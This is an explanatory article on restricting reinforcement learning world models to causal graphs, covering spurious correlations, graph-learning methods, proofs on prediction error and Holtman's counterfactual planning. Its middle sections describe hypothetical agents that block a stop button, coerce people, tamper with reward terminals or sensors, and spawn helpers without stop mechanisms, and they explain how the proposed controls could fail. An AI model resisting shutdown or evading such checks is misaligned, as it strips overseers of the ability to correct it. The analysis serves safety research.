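# Restricting a reinforcement learning agent's world model to a causal graph, and whether it makes the agent safer

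## World models, causal graphs and the ways an agent can be exploited

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to choose actions that earn it a high total reward. Some agents learn by trial and error alone. Others also learn a world model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and use it to compare actions before taking any. In an ordinary world model, every input may influence every prediction, so the model can learn coincidences in its training data along with real effects. Several research groups have therefore proposed a causal restriction, under which the model predicts each variable using only the variables that a causal graph lists as its causes. They hope that an agent with such a model will choose better in unfamiliar conditions, and that the model will contain fewer errors that the agent's own planning, or an outsider,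 could exploit.

### Planning with a learned model

Researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, such as a car's position and speed, and the agent takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent's task is to find one with a high expected total reward. A discount factor between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

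The agent does not have the true rule for how one state follows another, so it uses a learned world model instead. In model-based reinforcement learning, "world model" usually means the part of the agent that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Researchers also apply the term to simulators and even to the implicit knowledge in a large generative model, as Kori and Russo (2026) note in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*.

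*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that records transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken and the next state. A learning algorithm turns this record into a prediction function. The prediction function, the current state and a reward function together define an imagined environment, which Holtman calls the planning world. The agent computes which policy would earn the most reward there, then takes that policy's action in the real environment.

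The planner, which compares the actions, can be quite simple. The one in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) takes a handful of candidate actions and simulates each for three steps, with the action at the first step and no action after that while its effects spread. It discards every candidate predicted to break a safety rule at any step, then picks the remaining one that scores best on the goal. If none remains, it defers, meaning it does not act. From the second step on, the world model predicts from its own earlier output, so a mistake about one variable can pass into the predictions for others.

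An agent that can act freely will sometimes discover such mistakes by acting on them and seeing what happens. An offline reinforcement learning agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour, so it cannot test a doubtful prediction before deployment.

### Causes, correlations and interventions

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car whose speed depends on the gas and brake pedals but not on the windscreen wipers. On rainy days, the wipers are on and the car slows because of the rain. A world model trained only on such days predicts that the car will slow whenever the wipers come on. This prediction is false on a dry day, and an agent that needs to slow down might switch on the wipers. The wipers are a spurious variable because they correlate with the outcome in the training data without causing it.

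Good predictions alone do not rule this out. As Zhu and colleagues remark, a rooster's crow may predict sunrise without error, but an agent that thought the crow caused the sunrise would force the rooster to crow to get a sunny day.

A causal graph represents the distinction that such an agent lacks. It is a diagram of variables in which an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. The graph is based on a structural causal model, and *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definition of one: a set of variables, a noise term for each, a probability distribution over the noise, and one equation, or mechanism, per variable that computes it from its direct causes and its noise. An indirect cause does not appear in the equation. In one of the paper's examples, fruit protected sailors from scurvy only through vitamin C, so the arrows run from fruit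 to vitamin C and from vitamin C to scurvy, and the equation for scurvy does not include fruit.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) gives the example of an agent that sets "door open" to true. An intervention replaces the variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. On the graph, this removes every arrow into the variable and keeps the arrows out of it. The standard notation for an intervention is "do". In the rainy log, P(slowing | wipers on) is high because it covers only the moments when the wipers happened to be running. A planner needs P(slowing | do(wipers on)), the probability of slowing if somebody switched the wipers on regardless of the weather, which is no higher than the chance of slowing in general.

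An agent's actions are themselves interventions, and an ordinary model often predicts their effects correctly. Kori and Russo set out two conditions for reading a prediction conditioned on an action as the effect of an intervention. Nothing unmeasured may drive both the action and the outcome once the state is given, and the data must include the relevant actions in the relevant states. Madapathi concludes from this that an unrestricted model with enough such data can learn the right answer without any causal machinery. The rainy log fails the second condition even if it contains a rain reading, because it has no moments when the wipers are running and the road is dry.

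The case for a causal restriction therefore depends on what happens when data are scarce or the situation is new. Madapathi argues that modularity helps here. If each variable has its own mechanism, and an action replaces exactly one of them, then a planner can predict the effect of actions that never occurred together in training by combining separately learned mechanisms.

### The restriction as a formula

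For each variable i, a causally restricted world model computes

xᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ( mᵢ ⊙ [x(t), a(t)] ) + εᵢ(t)

Here x(t) is the list of state variables at time t, a(t) is the action, fᵢ is the mechanism of variable i (often a small neural network), and εᵢ is noise. The mask mᵢ has a 1 for each input that causes variable i and a 0 for every other input. The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the mask sets every input that is not a cause to zero before the mechanism receives it. An unrestricted model has a mask of all ones. Because causes lie at time t and effects at t+1, the graph has no cycles within a single step, and a variable can cause its own next value.

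One version of the car example has three state variables (rain, wipers and speed), and the action is braking. A sensor controls the wipers based on the rain.

| Prediction | Rain now | Wipers now | Speed now | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next rain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next wipers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the road is dry, the car is doing 60 and the planner considers switching on the wipers. This is an intervention, so the planner sets the wipers' value directly and ignores the second row. The inputs are then rain 0, wipers 1, speed 60, brake 0. The mask in the third row changes them to 0, 0, 60, 0, which the speed mechanism would also receive with the wipers off, so the predicted speed is the same. An unrestricted model also uses the wipers' value of 1. The log it was trained on contains no case of wipers running without rain, so its prediction depends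 on how training happened to divide the slowing between rain and wipers, which always changed together. Zhu and colleagues have worked out how much error this can add.

Zhu and colleagues apply the mask to state and action together, as above, while Madapathi masks only the state and treats every action as an intervention that fixes one or more variables. The variables may be ones the agent observes, such as speed, or latent factors, which the model constructs during learning. Latent factors make the restriction harder to interpret, because a given factor may not correspond to any single thing in the world, such as the wipers.

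A mask can also worsen predictions when the graph is incomplete. If the car had no rain reading, the third row would contain only speed and brake, and the slowing in showers would end up in the noise term. An unrestricted model could still infer the rain from the wipers and would predict better on rainy days. Rain would then be an unobserved confounder, a common cause missing from the model, and Kori and Russo warn that unobserved confounders may distort causal inferences.

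The same example illustrates two kinds of ignorance. A known unknown is a quantity in the model whose value or effect is uncertain, such as how hard it will rain in the next minute. An unknown unknown is something that affects outcomes but is missing from the model, as black ice would be for the model in the table above.

### Where the graph comes from

Papers that speak of "causal world models" cover at least three different designs, and evidence for one does not automatically carry over to another.

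In some work the designer draws the graph and the agent learns only the mechanisms. In Holtman's planning worlds, for example, a person draws the diagram of states, actions and rewards, and the agent learns a function that predicts how the states change. The diagram puts nearly the whole environment in a single node, so the learned function can use any inputs inside that node. The designer may also draw arrows that deliberately depart from reality, which is the point of Holtman's method. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) uses a graph for an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, with separate equations for each action that influences a variable. According to the survey *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022), the causal relations are specified first and the agent learns the equations during training. That graph is used to explain the agent's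 behaviour and does not restrict a planner.

Other systems learn the graph from data and then enforce it. FOCUS, the algorithm of Zhu and colleagues, runs a statistical independence test on each pair of a current and a next variable, keeps the arrows that pass a threshold, and uses the resulting table of ones and zeros as the mask. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) measures how much one variable improves the prediction of another when all the rest are known. Its opening example is a robot in a room with two doors and a clock. A model without a mask also uses the other door and the time of day to predict the angle of one door, and may fail at an hour it never saw in training. *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a matrix of parameters that set the probability of each arrow, samples a graph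 from it, and predicts every variable from its parents in that graph.

A weaker design only encourages sparsity. Training penalizes each connection, so the model keeps those that improve accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty. This procedure doesn't test whether a connection is causal. If the wipers predict the slowing a little better than a noisy rain sensor does, the model may keep the wipers and drop the rain. Wang and colleagues make this objection to earlier sparse models. They add that, in practice, a large penalty tends to reduce accuracy on rare events, while a small one leaves spurious links to frequent events in place.

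They also compared graphs from their tests with graphs from a penalty, using the F1 score, which combines the share of real arrows found with the share of found arrows that are real. The tests scored 0.94 and the penalty 0.85 on the densest graph of a simulated chemistry task, and 0.75 and 0.59 on a robot manipulation task. But the penalty did better on the manipulation task by a measure of how well a method ranks real arrows above false ones, and the tests found only 61% of the real arrows in that task. Missing arrows matter more for an enforced graph than for a penalty, because a mask with a missing arrow blocks a real cause and the mechanism can never recover it from the data.

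Prediction error is a poor guide to whether a causal graph is right. In *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention* (2025), removing the sparsity penalty from the main model raised its mean squared error by about a fifth, from 2.90 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.46 × 10⁻⁴. But the distance between the learned graph and the true one, counted in wrong arrows, rose from 1.4 to 16.4 because the model connected every object to every other.

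Some methods fall between a penalty and an enforced graph. Madapathi's model starts with every arrow present, a penalty removes some during training, and the remaining arrows become a strict mask. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) does something similar with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Ordinary transformers weigh their inputs by "soft" attention, where an irrelevant object can keep a small weight and so still affect the prediction. SPARTAN either keeps or drops each connection, and penalises the number it keeps. The connections can change with the state, so two billiard balls have an arrow between them when they are about to collide and none when they are far apart. Such a graph can be much sparser than a fixed one, but Wang and colleagues warn that a model whose graph depends on the state may have the wrong causes in its graph when the state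 is unfamiliar.

### Three meanings of exploitation

Claims that a causal model is "harder to exploit" can refer to three different failures, and a mask does not bear on them equally.

Model exploitation occurs when the planner prefers a policy that looks better in the world model but is worse in the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this can happen without an adversary, because an agent that maximises reward under an imperfect model may find behaviour that does well in simulation and badly in reality. An inaccurate model is harmless as long as it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. The car exploits its model if the reward penalises hard braking and the planner switches on the wipers instead of braking. A correct mask removes this option and every error that enters through a spurious variable, but it doesn't correct errors inside a mechanism.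 If the speed mechanism overestimates how well the brakes work on a wet road, the planner will still take the bend too fast, even with a perfect graph.

In an adversarial attack, an outsider changes what the agent observes or encounters in order to make it behave badly. Somebody who can start the wipers by radio could make an unrestricted model predict a slowdown that never comes, and the planner might then brake too late. This attack fails against the masked model, which does not use the wipers to predict speed. A false reading from the rain sensor or the speedometer would still work, because the mask lets those inputs through. The restriction therefore leaves fewer inputs worth attacking but does not protect those that remain. It could even help an attacker who knows the graph, by showing which inputs to target.

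Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated reward while doing badly on what the designer wanted. It is formally similar to model exploitation, except that the reward function is wrong instead of the world model. A better world model does not fix reward hacking and may make it worse, since a planner can only choose a loophole that its model predicts correctly.

Holtman's example is an agent that makes paperclips and has an input terminal through which people can correct its reward function. One action makes ten paperclips. Another makes none, but enters a new reward function at the terminal that gives a reward of 10^10000 at the next step. With an accurate world model, the agent takes over the terminal. Holtman redraws the graph by hand so that, in the planning world, the reward at every step depends on the function that the terminal held at the start. The agent then gains nothing by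 tampering, and its reward for making paperclips is higher by ten.

This use of causal graphs is quite unlike the mask on the wipers, because the redrawn graph works because it is false. The terminal really does determine later rewards, and the planner must ignore that. Learning the graph from data would restore the original arrow. The protection is also incomplete, because the redrawn arrows cover the terminal's signal but the terminal is still a physical object in the environment. Holtman points out that the agent might take it apart for scrap metal to make more paperclips.

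## Ways of building a causal graph into a world model

Redrawing the arrows around an input terminal is one application of a method that Holtman calls counterfactual planning. The designer draws the large-scale structure of the agent's world model, and machine learning fills in the rest. Holtman wants the graph to differ from the environment in a few places that the designer chooses, whereas most other researchers in this field infer the graph from data because they want it to match the environment.

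This follows from the danger he has in mind. He writes about hypothetical systems that match or exceed people at general problem solving. He worries more that somebody will specify such an agent's goal slightly wrong than that the agent will mispredict the results of its actions. A powerful agent might achieve the misspecified goal perfectly and do great harm along the way. More accurate predictions would not prevent this, so his mechanisms aim to keep people able to stop or correct the agent.

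### Two diagrams and an agent definition

Each of Holtman's diagrams is a causal graph with a function above every node. In his introductory example, a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the two numbers. An arrow runs from each die to the score, and the function above the score is addition. To construct a counterfactual game, he redraws the graph and changes one function so that the red die always shows six. The new graph exactly describes a different game, in which the average score is 9.5 instead of 7.

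A diagram can be a theory of how something works or a specification of how it should work. Suppose a diagram of a dice game shows the score as the sum of two dice, and a player throws two ones but writes down 12. This refutes the diagram if it is a theory, but if it is a specification, the player has added wrongly. Holtman uses his diagrams to specify agents, so a false arrow in one isn't necessarily an error.

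An agent's specification consists of two diagrams and a definition that connects them. The learning world diagram shows the agent in its actual environment. The current state determines the action through the policy π, and the state and action determine the next state through a function S, which can remain unknown. Another row of nodes holds o, the record of transitions the agent has observed.

The planning world diagram begins at the current state s and has a similar chain of states and actions. A learned function L takes the place of S. The learning algorithm ℒ computes it from the record, so L = ℒ(o), and L(s′, s, a) is the predicted probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. The planning world also has reward nodes, which the learning world lacks. They define the expected utility

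Uₚ = E(R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …)

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. The policy π*ₚ is whichever policy makes Uₚ largest.

The agent's policy is then π(o, s) = π*ₚ(s), with L = ℒ(o). The agent takes the action in the real environment that would be best in the planning world. It builds a new planning world at every step because the state and the record have changed.

Holtman calls a learner "reasonable" if L becomes a good enough approximation of S after some time. Perfect learning is possible in toy worlds but generally not in complex ones. His definition does not mention reward, so a designer can judge how well the agent predicts separately from how well it achieves its goal. He thinks other frameworks make stop buttons look harder to build than they are because those frameworks measure learning by the reward it brings.

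The agent described so far is an ordinary model-based agent. Its hand-drawn graph gives protection only when the designer edits the planning world and leaves the learning world unchanged. Holtman's paper contains several such edits, including one for an oracle, an AI system whose only action is to display an answer to a question about the future.

| Agent | Change to the planning world | Incentive removed | Problem that remains |
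|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon agent | It ends after N steps | Starting plans that pay off later than that | Harm within N steps |
| Stop-button agent | The stop mechanism is missing | Preventing a stop in order to keep earning reward | Other reasons to control the button |
| Input-terminal agent | Every reward depends on the terminal's first signal | Tampering with later signals | The terminal is still useful as scrap metal |
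| Oracle | People always see a blank screen | Giving answers that make themselves come true | People with a blank screen may consult another oracle |

Holtman calls the general aim indifference. The agent is indifferent to a node if a designer could replace that node's function with any other and leave the expected utility unchanged. The graph guarantees this when no chain of arrows leads from an action through the node to a reward, so that the agent gains nothing by influencing the node. The designer first draws an accurate planning world, then finds every such chain through the node and deletes or reroutes arrows until none is left. Deleting all the reward nodes would make the agent indifferent to everything but also useless, so the hard part is cutting no more than necessary.

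When the planning world differs from reality, L may have to make predictions about situations that the log doesn't cover. This problem arose with the wipers, and it arises again with the oracle. The oracle's planning world contains only blank screens, but its real users always see answers, so the log never shows how people behave without one. An earlier design by Armstrong and O'Rorke avoided this problem by occasionally withholding an answer from the real users.

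### The stop-button agent

The stop-button agent has an operating mode, m, which is either "go" or "stop". In "go" mode it follows the policy from the planning world, and in "stop" mode it does nothing. The mode changes according to this rule:

m(t+1) = stop, if m(t) = stop, or somebody has pressed the button, or t > Tₘₐₓ, or Uₚ > Uₘₐₓ; otherwise go

The time limit Tₘₐₓ guards against something happening to the people who would press the button. The last condition concerns an agent that becomes too capable too quickly for people to react. Holtman treats Uₚ, the reward the agent expects to collect, as a measure of its power, whether that power comes from intelligence or resources.

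In the planning world, pressing the button has no effect on what the agent can do next, although the agent may still predict quite accurately when somebody will press it.

Suppose the agent makes 10 paperclips a step, looks ten steps ahead without discounting, and expects somebody to press the button after the third step. It could prevent this by spending the whole first step blocking access to the button. The predicted numbers of paperclips are as follows.

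| Planning world | Leave the button alone | Block the button first |
|---|---|---|
| With the stop mechanism | 30 | 90 |
| Without it, as Holtman proposes | 100 | 90 |

Holtman's agent leaves the button alone, makes 30 paperclips and stops. It had forecast 100, and the design relies on that error. This is technically model exploitation, because the planner chose a policy that looks better in the world model but earns less in reality, although here the designer wants the agent to earn less.

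Holtman distinguishes between the agent in the planning world and the agent in the real environment. Only the first has the paperclip reward. The second carries out the resulting policy, and if it is said to have a goal of its own, that goal is to follow the policy. Holtman uses this distinction to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that the stop mechanism reduces its reward and would remove it.

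Holtman concedes that the design removes only the direct incentive to protect the button. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips might consider threatening people into helping. If L models human behaviour well, it will predict that threats work better once nobody can reach the button, because people who think they can stop the agent have less reason to obey it. The agent then has an indirect incentive to block the button. This incentive disappears if the agent predicts that its overseers will always reach the button first. If the agent predicts a good chance of getting there first itself, the planned coercion may raise Uₚ above the ceiling and stop the agent before it begins. Holtman calls this the lucky case. In the unlucky case, Uₚ stays below the ceiling and the agent is unsafe.

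The agent might also damage the mechanism for some unrelated reason, or because an error in L makes a damaging action look harmless. Many learning agents occasionally take random actions to explore, and one of those could break the mechanism. According to Holtman, no technique can eliminate these risks, so a powerful agent needs several redundant mechanisms and layers of oversight.

Another problem is that the agent might build a second agent to help it make more paperclips. It would have no reason to give this helper a stop mechanism, because a stop mechanism earns no reward in the planning world. The power ceiling may stop the first agent before it finishes the helper, but if the helper is already running, stopping the first agent does not stop the helper. Holtman describes the general problem of stopping such helpers as unsolved.

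The hardware that runs the agent needs protection too. If a sensor counts the paperclips, an agent with an accurate world model may find it easier to tamper with the sensor, or with the computer that receives its signal, than to make more paperclips. Holtman's first remedies change the reward function. One caps the reward per step, which limits the total gain from tampering to some amount B. Another adds burglar-alarm sensors and penalizes the agent for setting them off. If the penalty is 200B, a plan with a 99% chance of going unnoticed still has an expected penalty of 2B, which is more than the agent could gain.

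He then adds a decoy that does depend on the edited graph, a button that gives more reward than tampering would and sits behind an alarm with a smaller penalty. An agent that finds an easy way past the alarms should go for this button first, and pressing it shuts the agent down. The planning world leaves out the shutdown, so the agent has no reason to disable it beforehand.

All these measures depend on how well L predicts the real environment. Holtman's paper contains no experiments with the stop-button agent, so the case for the stop button rests on the argument from the graph. He does refer to simulations of the input-terminal agent in his earlier work.

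### Whether a learner could restore what the designer removed

Holtman also presented the method from *Counterfactual Planning* (2021) in a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for discussing AI safety research. A commenter on the post about safety interlocks, published on 5 February 2021, expected advanced agents to learn a huge, constantly changing graph of their own, and objected that a designer who wanted to remove the idea "I get turned off" from such a graph would first have to find its node. The agent might then reinvent the node by working out that it could be turned off, even if it had never experienced this. It might also arrive at the idea in four unconnected ways, and the designer would have to find all four.

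Holtman answered that the programmer writes the large-scale structure of the planning world and learning determines only what happens inside the state nodes, so his method does not involve searching a learned graph. He expects the agent to learn about the button, but it cannot learn that a press ends its ability to act, because that connection would lie in the part of the model that the programmer wrote. He contrasted this with keeping the button secret. He wrote that it would be hard to keep a curious agent from eventually finding out, and safety would then depend on what it did with that knowledge.

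He added that if learning is perfect, so that L = S, the probability of a direct incentive to protect the button is provably zero. Only a large and specific error would create such an incentive. For example, L might wrongly predict that the button sets off explosives in the paperclip factory. Or L might contain a model of the agent's own computer, including the fact that it stops after a press. If L predicted that the environment would respond half the time to the action under consideration and half the time to what the modelled computer would do, the agent would lose part of its control after a press, and so would have a reason to prevent one.

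This reply answers the objection as the commenter put it, since inventing a concept inside a state node does not change the arrows outside it. But the approach then depends on L responding correctly to the agent's actions, and Holtman's paper shows that good performance on past data does not ensure this. A table that lists which state followed each state in the record would predict the record perfectly while ignoring the actions. To rule out such functions, he relies on a preference for simpler ones and on a large record, ideally one that includes random exploration. He also lists exploration as a way the stop mechanism could fail, so the designer has to trade off the risk of learning a bad function against the risk of that failure.

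L could easily learn a harmful error. Holtman allows the record to include earlier runs of the agent, and people may have stopped some of those by pressing the button. After every press, the agent did nothing and paperclip production stopped. If the agent was rarely idle at other times, the record does not show whether the press or the inactivity stopped production. The button is then a spurious variable, like the wipers. If L learns that the button stops production, it predicts that a press will do so whatever the agent does, and the direct incentive returns even though the hand-drawn graph is intact. A causal mask inside the state node could block the false connection, but Holtman's graph does not specify any structure inside that node.

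About six months later, the same commenter and Holtman discussed whether hand-written parts belong in advanced world models. Holtman called combining hand-written and learned parts almost routine software engineering. In a causal graph, each node has its own function, and a programmer can write that function or have an algorithm learn it. He argued that people who build industrial robots and self-driving cars still write parts of their world models by hand, and that theorists overlook this option because learning everything from scratch is in fashion.

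The commenter doubted that this would scale. An agent that enters new rooms and handles new objects has to add nodes, and it may use the programmer's nodes wrongly or not at all. If a programmer supplies a model of human beings so that the agent will care about them, the agent might also apply it to teddy bears and trade people's welfare against the bears'. Or it might build a separate model of people from scratch, as it would for a complicated machine, and the concern for their welfare would no longer apply.

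Holtman said that this misread his diagrams, in which one node typically stands for an enormous part of the world rather than a single concept. That is a fair description of his method, but such large nodes limit what it can do. A designer can use it to control how the agent's decisions, rewards and stop mechanism connect to the environment as a whole, but can't protect something represented only inside the learned part, such as a particular person, by moving arrows in the diagram.

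Holtman's paper considers an exception, where the learned state is a readable list of physical objects. A designer could then edit the list before planning, for instance by adding an imaginary barrier around the agent's computer, which saves the cost of a real one. This requires a learner that produces readable states, and Holtman notes that a learner might instead produce something close to a black box.

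### Inferring the graph from data

Removing false connections between state variables requires a finer graph, with a separate node for each variable. Researchers usually infer such graphs from data, and most have focused on efficiency or generalisation. Zhu and colleagues wanted to learn better policies from a fixed dataset. Wang and colleagues wanted a model that stays accurate in unfamiliar states and can be reused for new tasks. Madapathi's work is closer to Holtman's concerns because its planner checks predicted outcomes against safety rules.

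All of these methods need variables to connect. If the agent receives camera images, something must first turn the pixels into variables, and a graph over badly chosen variables may be of little use. Every arrow points from one time step to the next, because causes precede effects. With n variables and k action inputs, there are n(n + k) possible arrows, and the method has to determine which of them are real.

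One way is to test for conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent if, once the other variables are known, learning one of them gives no further information about the other. The following invented log of 1,000 moments shows why the other variables have to be taken into account. The driver sometimes forgets to switch the wipers on or off, so they do not always match the weather.

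| Weather | Wipers | Moments | Moments when the car slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | On | 360 | 216 (60%) |
| Rain | Off | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Dry | On | 60 | 6 (10%) |
| Dry | Off | 540 | 54 (10%) |

Over the whole log, the car slows in 53% of the moments with the wipers on and 13% of those with the wipers off. Within each kind of weather, the wipers make no difference to how often the car slows, so the test removes the arrow from wipers to speed. No statistical method could separate the effect of the wipers from that of the weather without the 100 moments when the two did not match.

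In general, the test keeps an arrow from variable j to variable i if

E[ log p(xᵢ(t+1) | all inputs at t) − log p(xᵢ(t+1) | all inputs at t except xⱼ) ]

is clearly above zero. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, measures how much worse the prediction of variable i becomes without variable j. With many continuous variables it is hard to estimate, and researchers often train neural networks to do it.

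Reading the surviving arrows as causes requires assuming that the model includes every common cause. If the log had no rain reading, the test would keep the arrow from wipers to speed. It also requires assuming that every real effect shows up in the data. This fails for a car on cruise control, which presses the gas just hard enough to cancel out each hill and keep the speed constant. Neither the gas nor the slope then seems to affect speed. A test may remove both arrows, and a planner with that mask could not predict what happens when it takes over the pedals.

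Choosing the test's threshold is also difficult. With 50 variables and 5 action inputs, there are 2,750 possible arrows. If 2,500 of them are not real, a test with a 5% false alarm rate will keep about 125 of those. A stricter threshold keeps fewer false arrows, but it also drops real ones whose effects are weak or rare. FOCUS, the algorithm of Zhu and colleagues, has this tradeoff because it relies on independence tests.

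Another approach learns the mask and the mechanisms together. Each possible arrow has an adjustable number θᵢⱼ, which a standard function σ converts into a probability between 0 and 1. At each training step the program draws a mask from these probabilities, makes predictions with it, and adjusts both the mechanisms and the θᵢⱼ to reduce

prediction error + λ · Σ σ(θᵢⱼ)

Here λ is the penalty per arrow. Training uses gradients, making small changes in whichever direction lowers the total. An arrow that is either present or absent has no gradient, so programs use a smooth approximation during training. *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* is one of the papers whose methods learn arrow probabilities.

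Penalizing each arrow by λ avoids thousands of separate tests, but someone has to choose λ in advance, which means deciding which effects matter. If λ is 0.01, an arrow that reduces the average error by 0.03 stays. An arrow from a warning light that reduces the error by 5, but only in one step out of a thousand, reduces the average error by just 0.005, so training removes it. That arrow may be the most important one in the graph for safety, yet the designer might never notice it is missing, because average accuracy would hardly change.

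### Choosing actions that expose false arrows

Both approaches use whatever data they are given. An agent that can act while it learns can instead collect data to test an uncertain arrow in the graph. In the car example, it would switch on the wipers on a dry day and see whether the speed changes.

*Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin et al., 2020) turns this idea into a training method. The method infers a causal graph from the agent's experience, rewards the agent for carrying out an intervention that could reveal an error in the graph, and uses the new data to improve it. In a simple grid world, this produced better causal models than data from an agent acting at random or from one trained on the environment's ordinary reward. An agent that is good at its task tends to repeat the same behaviour, which keeps the same coincidences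 in its data. Volodin and colleagues expected causal models to be easier to interpret, need less data and cope better with changed inputs. Coping with changed inputs bears on safety, but the experiment measured the quality of the models, not the harm that agents did.

Learning the graph by experiment requires variables that the agent can influence. A driving agent can switch on the wipers, for example, but it has to wait for rain. An offline agent cannot use this method because it has only logged data. Some experiments are also dangerous, such as braking on ice to learn how the brakes work there. A reward for testing doubtful arrows may push the agent towards the situations it understands least, so a designer would probably want to restrict such tests to a simulator or to actions whose worst outcome is tolerable.

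### Graphs that change with the situation

A single fixed graph has to contain every arrow that is ever needed. For example, pushing a door moves it only when it is unlocked. The graph must still include the arrow from the push to the door's position, and the mechanism has to learn from data when the push has no effect. With many objects that only occasionally touch, a fixed graph ends up with arrows between nearly all of them and restricts the world model very little.

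*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* replaces the single graph with a Meta-Causal Graph, a collection of smaller graphs with a rule for choosing among them. The rule depends on a "meta state", a latent factor that the model infers from what it observes. In the earlier formula, the mask mᵢ becomes mᵢ(u), where u is the meta state. In the door example, u would distinguish locked from unlocked, and only the unlocked graph would have the arrow from push to position.

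The idea is that when causes seem to change, the agent has often seen only part of a fixed mechanism. Someone who did not know about locks might think that doors obey different laws on different days. The agent therefore has to discover the meta states as well as the causal graph for each one. Curiosity guides its choice of interventions towards those that should tell it more about the causal structure, and it revises the meta states and graphs as results come in. The paper tests the method on synthetic tasks and a simulated robot arm, and reports that it generalises to contexts the agent had not seen. The method is meant to make the world model more accurate and general, and the paper does not test whether the agent behaves more safely.

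SPARTAN also lets its connections vary with the state, but it uses a sparsity penalty to find them, whereas the Meta-Causal Graph groups situations explicitly and the agent experiments to tell them apart. With grouping, the model has to learn each graph from only part of the data, and it can also put a situation in the wrong group. If it assigns a locked door to the unlocked group, it applies a graph that may be correct for other doors, and the planner will predict that pushing the door opens it. An agent that has met only unlocked doors has no second group to choose, so it will make this mistake with the first locked door it meets.

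## Proofs about prediction error and robustness

An agent that learns from a fixed log cannot experiment, so it has more to gain from a causal mask than an agent that can. Zhu and colleagues proved a version of this claim for linear models, which predict with a weighted sum of their inputs. In their theorems, every spurious variable the model uses raises an upper bound on the model's error.

### Why a log may not settle the weights

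Suppose that, in the log, an outcome and a spurious variable both follow the same cause:

outcome = b · cause + noise

spurious = g · cause + slack

Here b is the true effect of the cause, g is the rate at which the spurious variable rises with the cause in the log, and the slack is the part of the spurious variable that does not vary with the cause. Outside the log, the cause and the spurious variable may be unrelated.

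Now suppose the model gives the spurious variable a weight of s and the cause a weight of b − s·g. Its prediction is

(b − s·g) · cause + s · spurious = b · cause + s · slack

Without slack, every value of s gives the same prediction on the log. Infinitely many weightings therefore fit equally well, and the data cannot be used to identify the correct one, s = 0 (Lemma 4.1 in the paper).

In the wiper example, let rain be 1 or 0, let rain slow the car by 1 unit (say, 10 km/h), and let the wipers in the log always match the rain. Then b and g are both 1. The table gives the slowing that four of the equally good weightings predict.

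| Weight on rain | Weight on wipers | Rain, wipers on | Dry, wipers off | Dry, wipers on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The log contains only the situations in the third and fourth columns, where all four weightings are right. Training programs often break such ties with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, a method called ridge regression. That sum is ½ for the second row and at least 1 for the others, so a very small penalty selects the second row. The planner's model then predicts that using the wipers on a dry day will slow the car by half a unit, or 5 km/h, though they have no effect on its speed. If the driver forgets to turn on the wipers in the rain, the model predicts only half the real slowing. A mask that blocks the wipers leaves only the first row, which is correct in every case.

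The tie is exact only if the wipers match the rain perfectly. Otherwise, a spurious weight adds s² times the variance of the slack to the average squared error on the log, so a model trained without a penalty would settle on s = 0 given enough data. The penalty pulls the other way, and the outcome depends on its strength. Zhu and colleagues set it with a rule called the Hoerl–Kennard formula, which in their derivation makes the penalty proportional to the variance of the slack. The spurious weight is then

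s = b·g / [ b² + g² + 1 + (σ²ₛₚᵤ / σ²꜀ₐᵤ)(1 + 1/b²) ]

where σ²ₛₚᵤ is the variance of the slack and σ²꜀ₐᵤ is the variance of the cause. The next table compares this with a fixed penalty of 0.01, using the more general expression in the paper's appendix. Both b and g are 1, and so is the variance of the rain.

| Variance of the slack | Weight on wipers, Hoerl–Kennard penalty | Weight on wipers, fixed penalty |
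|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

With a small fixed penalty, even modest variety in the log removes most of the spurious weight, leaving little for the mask to remove. Under the Hoerl–Kennard rule, the penalty grows with the variety, so the model keeps a substantial weight on the wipers. Zhu and colleagues also prove that s always lies between −½ and ½, but this bound depends on that rule too. With no slack and a tiny fixed penalty, s is close to b·g/(1 + g²), which is 2 when b is 4 and g is 1.

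### From prediction errors to policy values

Theorem 4.4 in the paper turns the spurious weight into a bound on the expected size of the prediction error:

error ≤ Xₘₐₓ · |s| · (|g| + 1) + ε꜀

Xₘₐₓ is the largest value an input can take, and ε꜀ is the largest error that noise can cause when the weights are correct. Each additional spurious variable adds another term like the first. If the model's mask is correct, only ε꜀ remains.

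In the wiper example, with s = ½ and no noise, the bound is 1. The actual error is never more than ½, because the rain and wiper variables are each 0 or 1, while the bound also allows for inputs with opposite signs.

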